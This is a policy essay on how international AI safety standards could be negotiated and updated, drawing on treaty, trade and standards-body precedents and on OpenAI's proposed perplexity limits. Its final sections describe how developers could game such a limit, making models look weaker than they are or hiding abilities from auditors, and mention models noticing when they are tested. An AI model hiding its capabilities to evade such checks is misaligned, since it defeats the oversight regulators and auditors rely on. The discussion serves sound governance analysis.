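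Waiting periods also show why national standards should be equally strict. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait that applied only in the United States could use up to a quarter of a twelve-month lead, or half of a six-month one.

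InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes protecting the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access from China to data centres. That could give American developers time to be careful, but it could also make China less willing to accept the same limits. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had already called his September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

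## Whether bargaining sinks to the least strict party

Suppose the United States and China negotiated a waiting period before developers could use a new model to help build the next one. If the United States wanted 90 days and China would accept no more than 14, they could agree on at most 14. If a third country joined and would accept only 7, the longest period all three could agree on would fall to 7. Any party can refuse to sign, so the agreed standard can be no stricter than the least willing party will accept. Critics call this result the lowest common denominator. A larger group is more likely to include a party that will accept only a weak standard.

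Opinions on AI differ enough that bargaining down to the least strict party would matter. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for treaties that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Even among these supporters of a treaty, the suggested thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Governments that oppose a treaty would widen the range further. Some existing wording, such as the Paris Declaration's promise of outside testing "where appropriate", also fits the argument that bargaining sinks to the least strict party.

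The argument is strongest when every party has a veto, a failed negotiation leaves a lax rule in place, the parties have nothing else to trade, and the others can't go ahead without the least willing party. Many treaty negotiations look like this, but there are other ways to write a standard.

### What "consensus" means at ISO

The main international standards bodies can reach consensus without giving everyone a veto. The procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), which also govern the two organizations' joint AI committee, define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", and state that it need not mean unanimity.

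The committee's leaders decide whether an objection is serious enough to count. If it is, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal.

Countries then vote on the draft through their national standards bodies. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against the draft without technical comments do not count. A country that opposed a safety test only because of its cost would therefore need a technical objection, though its experts could probably find one.

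If five participating members all vote on an ISO standard, four must be in favor. If one abstains, three of the other four are enough. So one reluctant country can't block the standard, and a second can help it pass by abstaining.

ISO can overrule a minority more easily than a treaty conference can, because its standards are voluntary. Countries on the losing side can ignore the result, as the EU did after Codex outvoted it on ractopamine. A licensing authority would need the losing side to comply, so developers and their governments would fight much harder over its voting rule.

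### Five licensees and two defaults

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the voting rule and on what happens if the vote fails. In it, strictness runs from 0, which means no requirements, to 10, which means that nobody may release a new frontier model. Five licensed developers prefer 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If they fail to agree on a new rule, a default rule applies. Each developer accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preference as the default is.

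Suppose the default is 3, a fairly lax existing rule, and the strictest developer makes the proposal. Each developer accepts any standard at least as close to its preference as the default is. The developer that prefers 2 accepts anything from 1 to 3, the one that prefers 4 accepts 3 to 5, and the one that prefers 5 accepts 3 to 7. The two strictest accept anything from 3 upwards.

Under unanimity, the only number all five developers will accept is 3, so nothing changes. If four votes are enough, the proposer can ignore the laxest developer and get 5. Under a simple majority, the proposer needs only two other votes and can get 7, because the developer that prefers 5 and the one that prefers 7 will both accept it.

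Now suppose the default is 10, because the old standard has expired and nobody can get a licence until the developers agree on a new one. This time the laxest developer makes the proposal. The developer that prefers 9 is only one step from the default, so it will accept nothing below 8. The one that prefers 7 will accept nothing below 4. The other three dislike the default so much that they would accept 2. The result is 8 under unanimity, 4 if four of the five votes are required, and 2 under a simple majority.

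The proposer matters too, as the table shows by reversing the roles:

| Default | Who proposes | Unanimity | Four of five | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The strictest developer | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | The laxest developer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | The laxest developer | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | The strictest developer | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Unanimity produces the weakest standard in the top row but a strict one when the default is 10. It gives the most bargaining power to whichever developer is happiest with the default, and that is the laxest developer only when the default is lax. The default therefore matters as much as the voting rule. Someone who wants strict standards should prefer a low voting threshold when the default is lax and a high one when it is strict.

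The same reasoning shows how to build a ratchet, a procedure that makes a standard easier to tighten than to loosen. Suppose a simple majority has raised the standard from 3 to 7, which then becomes the default for the next vote. If a simple majority can also loosen it, the laxest developer can propose 3. The developers that prefer 2 and 4 will accept because 3 is closer to what they want. The one that prefers 5 is two steps from either number and will also accept, so the standard will return to 3. But if loosening takes four votes out of five, the developers that prefer 7 and 9 can block the change.

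A ratchet would also let those two developers keep a requirement that had turned out to be useless. And the developer that prefers 5 might refuse to vote for 7 at all if it knew it could never go back, so the first increase might be smaller. Developers would probably accept a ratchet more readily if the rules let them remove a requirement once evidence showed it didn't work.

The example also assumes that developers bargain only over strictness. If the standard rose from 3 to 5, it would be two steps further from the laxest developer's preference and two steps closer to that of each of the three strictest. If each step is worth about the same to everyone, those three could compensate the laxest developer and still be better off, so the increase could pass even under unanimity. Governments could offer chips or access to the strongest models, as Altman's plan for a US-led forum would. Antitrust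 law would make such deals harder for companies.

### Who chooses the default

Trade negotiators kept consensus voting but reversed the default. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel's ruling that a country had broken the trade rules took effect only by consensus, so either party to the dispute could block it. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which governments created in 1995, a panel's report takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, and the winning country has no reason to agree. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, noted that GATT had authorized sanctions only once in its history, and believed that governments would not have agreed to such demanding trade rules without the change.

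The WTO also shows that reversing one default may not be enough. Appointing judges to its appeals body still required consensus, and by the end of 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments that the body could no longer hear cases. A losing country could then delay a ruling indefinitely by appealing it.

In most countries, a developer may release an AI model unless the government steps in. A licence would reverse that default. Researchers disagree about which default to choose, and they usually treat it as a question of who has to prove what. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he recommends tests convincing enough to do that, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".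 If A, B and C could not agree on a biological test, Righetti's approach would probably leave all three free to release their models, and Miotti and Wasil's would prevent all three from doing so.

Governments could also put an expiry date in the standard, so that licences lapsed unless the parties agreed on a new version. This would create the default of 10 in the example, but only if everyone believed the licences would lapse. Ministers facing the shutdown of their country's most valuable companies might extend the old standard for another year. If the developers expected that, they would bargain as if the default were still 3.

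The harder problem is that the parties also have to agree on the default. In the example, the developer that prefers 2 is one step from today's rule. If it accepted a default of 10 and unanimity then led to a standard of 8, it would be six steps from the new standard, so it would have good reason to reject a strict default at the start. A national legislature can impose one without the developers' consent. Countries negotiating a treaty have no legislature above them, so a strict international default would require the least willing government to accept it, voluntarily or under pressure.

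### Wide membership or strict rules

Negotiators can also go ahead without the least willing party. In the example with a default of 3, the four developers other than the least strict one could unanimously accept 5. If the developer that prefers 4 also stayed out, the remaining three could accept 7. The two strictest developers alone could accept 9.

But the outsiders would still be at 3, and a thief looking for model weights could target them instead. Three developers with excellent security and two with poor security might be little safer than five with poor security.

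Outsiders also benefit from safety measures they don't pay for. The economist Scott Barrett modeled this problem for environmental treaties in 1994. He found that a treaty with no outside enforcer can attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries acting separately.

A simplified version with five developers shows why. A theft from any developer could harm all five, so suppose each security upgrade gives every developer a benefit worth 1 and costs the developer that makes it 2.5. A developer upgrading alone would lose 1.5. If two upgraded, each would lose 0.5. If three upgraded, each would receive 3 and pay 2.5, for a gain of 0.5, so three might form a group.

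The other two developers would receive 3 and pay nothing. If either joined, it would receive 4 and pay 2.5, leaving only 1.5, so both would stay out. The three members would stay, because if one left, the upgrade would no longer be worthwhile for the other two and all the benefits would disappear. The group would be stable at three members, and the total gain would be 7.5, compared with 12.5 if all five upgraded.

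Now suppose the upgrade costs 4.5. It would be worthwhile only if all five developers took part, so nobody could leave without ending the agreement. All five would join, but each would gain only 0.5. A treaty can therefore have full membership and still achieve very little.

Downs and colleagues raised the possibility of limiting membership to states that would seldom need to break the rules. The remaining members could agree on stricter rules and enforce them, which might more than make up for the missing members. They suggested that this may be one reason many of the most demanding agreements have few members. But they said they did not know whether governments must sometimes choose between solving a problem aggressively and building a wide community of states.

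Frontier AI makes this choice easier in one respect, since a strict agreement would need only the few countries that have frontier developers, while a climate treaty needs nearly two hundred. But it would need both the United States and China, which are among the most reluctant, because leaving out an unwilling country doesn't help much if that country trains the strongest models.

### Whether good compliance means an easy treaty

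Optimists about international rules can point out that countries usually keep the agreements they sign. In the 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, argued that this happened with little enforcement. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or staff, or economic and social changes that governments couldn't control. They recommended technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness about what each country was doing. They thought punishment was expensive and could damage later cooperation.

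Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disagreed about the reason. They compared treaties to the music school orchestras choose. An orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier pieces. Governments also choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect countries to break. High compliance may only show that governments agreed to do roughly what they would have done anyway.

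Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it required countries to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and can punish cheating by going back to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5% cut needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

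The SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had few enforcement provisions, but they also required little. The interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building no new ones. The later SALT II treaty would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%.

Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the ozone treaty, and Barrett argued that the treaty may not have done much better than countries acting separately. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, had almost no meaningful limits and no way to enforce the few it had. Pollution increased under it.

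Where rules became stricter over time, as in trade and European integration, enforcement became stronger too. When governments tried a demanding treaty without enforcement, many of them cheated. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, but Japan broke the limits systematically and often secretly. Its battleship Yamato was 95% heavier than announced.

The most obvious counterexamples are treaties that were both demanding and lightly enforced. The START treaty cut long-range nuclear missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by 40%, and another agreement eliminated a whole class of missiles from Europe. Downs and colleagues acknowledged these cases but doubted that the treaties were as demanding as they looked, because the Soviet Union was changing and then collapsed. That may be true, but it makes their theory harder to disprove, because one could explain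 away almost any successful treaty by saying that the countries would have changed course anyway.

The ozone evidence has a similar weakness. Companies and governments may have cut the chemicals early because they expected the treaty to require it, and the timing alone can't show what they would have done without it. The treaty's members also tightened it repeatedly in later years, so an agreement that starts with modest demands can become stricter. Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Cheaper monitoring software, for example, could make a strict AI standard acceptable to a company that would reject it today.

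Their warning is still useful for judging voluntary AI commitments. If all six companies that signed the White House accord meet its deadlines for internal controls, that will be good news, but it will be weak evidence that they would obey a rule that delayed a profitable model by three months. Better evidence would be a company complying with a requirement it had opposed, when doing so hurt its business and a rival was catching up.

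Governments may also prefer weak penalties. Downs and colleagues argued that political leaders keep the penalties for breaking trade rules low enough that they can still protect a domestic industry when the pressure to do so is strong. A government with a leading AI developer would have the same reason to prefer weak penalties, because it might one day want to excuse that developer from a test, and severe penalties would make this harder.

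### How commercial conflict slowed internet standards

Bargaining can also fail by taking too long. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its committees decide by "rough consensus", which requires the agreement of well over half of the active participants but not necessarily all. In the early 1990s the IETF was a small group, mostly from academia and government. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

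Simcoe studied whether more commercial IETF committees took longer to agree. He collected the 3,521 drafts that the committees received between 1993 and 2003 and analyzed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. For each committee, he measured the share of organizations on its email list that were commercial, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Companies may join the committees with the hardest technical problems, which would be slow anyway. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with another kind of document from the same IETF committees, which describes an idea or an experiment without endorsing it as a standard. These documents go through the same review, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. Technical difficulty should make the more commercial committees slower with both kinds of document, while commercial conflict should slow only their standards.

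Only the standards slowed down. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to non-binding documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, adding nearly eight months. On average, standards took 774 days and non-binding documents took 595.

The result held when Simcoe compared documents from the same committee, although the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point. Delays were longest for applications and other newer parts of the internet, where companies had their own products to protect, and shortest for the established technology underneath. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in return for support, whereas companies could trade favors across several committees.

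Some delay may have been worthwhile, because in Simcoe's model technology improves while a committee argues, so waiting can produce a better standard. Delays become excessive when participants hold out for their own technology and can't easily compensate one another. Simcoe didn't measure whether the slower standards were better or worse for users, and he noted that the IETF had managed a difficult transition while the internet grew rapidly.

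An AI safety committee would probably face more conflict than the IETF did. Internet companies need their products to work together, so they have a reason to agree on a common standard and use it. A developer gains nothing similar from adopting its rivals' security rules, and it may gain from quietly ignoring them. An AI committee would also be commercial from the start. But internet companies often fought over having to give up their own technology, which most safety tests don't require.

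During an eight-month delay, the cost of training a model to a given level would fall by more than half at the rate Ho and colleagues cited, so a threshold based on computing power could be badly out of date before the committee approved it. Delay also helps developers that prefer the existing rule. If that rule is lax, a developer can hold off a stricter one by prolonging the debate. If the old standard were about to expire, the same developer would want to agree on a replacement quickly.

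### When a strict group can pull others up

A strict group can change what other parties are willing to accept, whereas the lowest common denominator argument treats each party's preference as fixed. Part of this change comes from reassurance that rivals are bound too, which Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, expects to spread safety measures more widely. A developer that prefers a standard of 2 while its rivals are unbound might prefer 5 once they are at 5. The rest comes from the threat of losing customers.

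Oil tankers are the clearest case. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed the rules to require separate tanks for ballast water, which ships carry for stability, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks cost money and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect.

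Ronald Mitchell, who studied the case, generally doubts the value of punishment, but Downs and colleagues used his evidence to argue for it. Ports could refuse or detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate. One day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fines. The new requirement was also easier to check, because an inspector in port can see whether a ship has separate tanks, but nobody sees most of what it discharges in mid-ocean. Shipowners couldn't avoid the requirement by registering a ship in a more lenient country, because the ship still needed to enter the same ports.

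Trade policy is a more contentious example. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States retaliated, or publicly threatened to, in half of the cases it took to GATT. Some scholars credit this pressure with persuading other governments to accept the WTO's stronger system for settling disputes. Critics reply that only major powers can apply such pressure and that it works mainly against weaker countries. Both points seem right, which suggests it would work less well between the United States and China, since neither is weak.

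The London Effect that Caputo and colleagues hoped for resembles what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels Effect. A company that sells in Europe may follow EU rules everywhere, because making one product is cheaper than making several.

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that made these cases work:

| Condition | Oil tankers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers need the market | Tankers had to enter the ports of oil-importing countries | American developers need American and European customers; Chinese developers have a large home market |
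| Inspectors can check compliance | They could see the tanks | They can test a finished model, but can't easily see its training or its use inside the company |
| One product serves every market | A ship has the same tanks everywhere | Developers sell the same model widely, but can change its filters or availability by country |
| Buyers can manage without the seller | Other tankers could deliver the oil | Few companies offer models of similar ability |
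| Officials can keep the product out | A ship has to dock | They can block a company's online service, but not copies of a model whose weights are public |

The third condition holds for only some safeguards. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data or protecting its weights affects every copy, so if one large market required these safeguards, people everywhere would benefit. But a developer can set refusals and monitoring separately for each country. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed that developers can control who uses their models, so they could also offer a stricter version in Europe and a looser one elsewhere.

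Restricting market access also works only when a developer wants to sell something, so it would not affect a model that a company was still testing or used only for its own research. To cover such models, a strict group would have to make access to its market depend on how a company behaves before release. The EU could, for example, refuse to admit any of C's models unless C let inspectors examine its security. The tanker rule was similar, since it allowed a ship to unload oil only if the owner had built it to the required standard.

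In the earlier model of five developers, a threat of this kind could solve the free-riding problem. Three developers upgraded their security while two stayed out, because a fourth would have received 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. If outsiders lost sales worth 2, staying out would be worth only 1, so the fourth would join. The fifth would then get 2.5 by joining and 2 by staying out, so it would join too. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the penalty can be smaller than the cost of the upgrade. It only has to exceed that cost minus the benefit a developer gets from its own upgrade.

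Chips may offer better leverage than customers, because developers need them before they have a model to sell. Llerena notes that most companies producing high-quality AI chips are in the United States or allied countries, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacturing. A group that included these countries could refuse to sell chips to data centers that did not accept inspections, much as Trager and colleagues proposed. The group would need to act before China could make enough advanced chips itself. It would also need the participation of the United States, which has so far used chip restrictions to stay ahead of China rather than to persuade it to accept a common safety standard.

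## Whether standards can tighten as fast as AI improves

Even developers that want stricter rules may not be able to write them in time. ISO estimates that a standard takes about three years from first proposal to publication, and the models it covers keep improving while the committee works.

METR tracks that improvement by estimating the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. That length has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If AI could do one-hour tasks when a committee started three years of work on a standard, it could do tasks of about 13 working weeks by the time the committee published.

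Both figures are rough. METR's first version of the chart, in March 2025, put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, with faster growth toward the end. At seven months, three years would bring a 35-fold increase. The measure also favors tasks that a computer can check, such as coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

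Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than METR's chart implies. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far less between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. But even if real-world task length doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold while a committee spent three years writing a standard.

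Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It called its estimates very uncertain and put the true pace between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier one. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

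Committees could use AI to work faster too, but it does not yet help much with the hardest part, which is deciding what a standard should measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

### The EU's late standards

The European Union has already delayed part of its AI Act because the supporting standards were late. The Act sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and companies can show that they comply by following European standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and moved their target into 2026, the year the duties were due to begin.

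The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because companies would otherwise have had no agreed way to show they had met their duties. The National Law Review reported that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. The shorter delay is sixteen months, long enough for four doublings at METR's faster rate.

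These duties mostly concern how organizations use AI, so the delay does not directly affect frontier developers. The EU's code of practice, which does apply to them, took much less time. Independent experts appointed by the Commission started in autumn 2024 and published the final text in July 2025, about two months late. They did not need agreement from national standards bodies, and they left the hardest choice, how to define tiers of risk, to each signatory. A committee that had to agree on one limit for every developer would probably have taken longer.

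### How ship-safety rules change without ratification

Shipping had a similar problem in the 1960s. The convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety rules for merchant ships, and governments amend it through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect.

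Under the 1974 version, silence counts as consent to changes to most technical rules, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Article VIII requires the IMO to circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before its safety committee considers it. Two-thirds of the convention's members present and voting must approve, and at least a third of all members must be present. Every member then has a set period to object, normally two years and never less than one.

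The amendment fails if more than a third of the members object by the deadline, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later. Changes to the convention's main articles still need active acceptance by two-thirds of the members.

Governments have used tacit acceptance in most years since the early 1980s, and objections have rarely, if ever, blocked a change. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. In April 1988 governments adopted rules on monitoring ships' doors that took effect in October 1989. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they adopted security rules for ships and ports in December 2002 that took effect in July 2004.

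This is quick for a treaty, but six months of notice, a year for objections and another six months before the rule takes effect add up to at least two years, or six doublings at the faster rate. The IMO has also tried to bring most SOLAS amendments into force only once every four years, to give shipowners and shipyards time to prepare. AI developers would want the same predictability, with good reason, because new security for model weights also takes months to build.

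Tacit acceptance also lets a member country opt out of an amendment by objecting in time, even if too few others object to block it. Suppose the governments of A, B and C had a treaty with the same rules, and C's government objected to a new security requirement. Blocking it would take objections from more than a third of the members, so the requirement would take effect, but only for A and B.

Blocking an amendment under the tonnage test takes several countries, because no single country's fleet comes close to half the world's tonnage. The United States probably holds more than half the world's computing power, so it could block any amendment alone if an AI treaty counted computing power instead.

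### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, has a faster procedure that also binds parties that vote against a change. The parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through an adjustment. All parties must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting.

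An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice of it. It applies to every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The parties adjusted the protocol seven times between 1990 and 2018, each time by consensus, so the vote has served only as a fallback.

The treaty's 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted the treaty to end this use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

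The treaty requires the parties to review its controls at least every four years, using the findings of expert panels. One panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reports on whether industries have workable substitutes and what switching would cost. Many of its members come from industry, because the people who make refrigerators know which coolants work in them.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate, and that amendment took effect in 2019. An AI treaty could likewise put its thresholds for known dangers, such as biological weapons, in an annex that governments could change by vote. If models developed a dangerous ability that nobody had listed, governments would have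 to amend the treaty, which is slower.

The table compares how long these procedures take with METR's two doubling times. The IETF figure is the average Simcoe found for internet standards. The two treaty figures are minimums, counted from the day the parties receive a proposal.

| Procedure | Time | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
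| ISO standard | About 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| IETF internet standard | 774 days | About 80-fold | 12-fold |
| SOLAS amendment | 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 1 year | 8-fold | 3-fold |

These figures show that AI could change substantially during even the fastest of these procedures. We can't infer from them how much riskier models would become, because a longer task is not necessarily a more dangerous one.

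### Why ozone was easier

A tonne of CFCs did the same damage in 1992 as in 1987. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol took two years to agree, more CFCs reached the atmosphere, but they still knew what they were regulating. A frontier model released after two years of talks could have abilities that nobody had discussed when the talks began.

Governments could also count the tonnes of CFCs that factories produced and check the totals against air samples. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. No similar outside measurement would show that a company had secretly trained a model.

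Industry also had less to lose. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them could sell the replacements, so a stricter rule could bring them new customers. AI developers can't simply substitute a safe ability for a dangerous one, because the knowledge that helps a scientist design a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen. The protocol also banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 1991 a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch to replacements.

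### Thresholds agreed in advance

Another approach is to agree on stricter rules before anyone needs them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did this by scheduling cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals years ahead. An AI standard could use capability thresholds instead of dates. The developers might agree now that any model reaching a certain score needs a certain safeguard. The safeguard would be due as soon as a model reached that score, whether that took four months or four years.

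Developers may also find it easier to agree early, because nobody knows whose model will reach the threshold first. Once A's model has reached it, A has a product to protect, while B and C would gain from stopping A.

It is hard to find a measure that will still be useful for models that don't exist yet. Most tests stop being useful once models get nearly every question right. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* notes that models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4. A threshold on one of those tests could not have distinguished GPT-4 from anything stronger. In the essay, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure that he thinks will last longer.

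### What perplexity measures

Developers first pretrain a model, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then shape it further in post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. Perplexity measures how well pretraining worked.

To calculate log-perplexity, also called the loss, testers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and drop the minus sign. If a model gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to the three tokens that came next, the losses using natural logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average would be 1.03. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

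OpenAI published scores for its own models, going back to GPT-3.5. The table adds the average probability each score implies for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms and a geometric average.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Implied probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
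| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next window | About 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects major new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. That range is therefore an extrapolation, and no test has shown that models become dangerous there.

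Once OpenAI's models reached about 0.76, they began solving mathematical problems that researchers had been thinking about for years. Pachocki worries that a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and he thinks research on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. So far, OpenAI attributes most of its faster progress in 2026 to long-term research and computing investments, and a smaller part to automation.

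Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models become stronger and better at noticing when someone is testing them.

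This is a threshold agreed in advance, but its most important parts are still missing. Mint reports that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. Altman endorsed the idea and suggested that the signatories of the White House accord discuss it, since they had promised to set standards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to the limits.

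### Comparing scores between developers

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the same score would mean different things at different companies. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, and Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get lower scores per token.

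Suppose A and B have models that predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 160. A's tokenizer splits the passage into 200 tokens and B's splits it into 250, so A's loss per token is 0.80 and B's is 0.64. A rule that stops any model with a loss per token below 0.70 would stop B and let A continue, although neither model is better than the other.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would give both models 0.16. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft had also tested one of its own models on OpenAI's sample and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was simple because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had access to its test data. Most rivals use other tokenizers and don't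 have access to that data.

According to Manheim, three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that it would not be hard to adjust for tokenizers. They seem right about the adjustment. But Manheim also thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should make the adjustment itself, so that its rivals don't have to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

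A shared test would also need to use the same text for every developer's models. OpenAI found that how well its oldest models predict code is a poor guide to their abilities, because of what they trained on. A sample of one company's code could favor a developer that trains mostly on code. An independent body could choose a broader sample and keep it secret so that developers couldn't train on it. Whenever it replaced the sample, it would have to retest older models to keep the scores comparable.

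### Gaming the number

A perplexity limit would give developers a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, whereas they usually want high test scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, argued that a developer could easily worsen its model's perplexity score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on such a token would be infinite. One such token in the test would make the whole score infinite, and the model would appear incapable.

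An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler versions would be harder to detect. Suppose B started training its models to predict several tokens at once. B might have a good research reason for the change, but it might also worsen B's score on the official test. Larsen and colleagues say auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Even then, it might be unclear whether B had cheated.

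Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other measures. Larsen and colleagues also consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

### What the limit would miss

Stein-Perlman also objected that a limit on pretraining would leave later training free, a weakness that Pachocki partly concedes.

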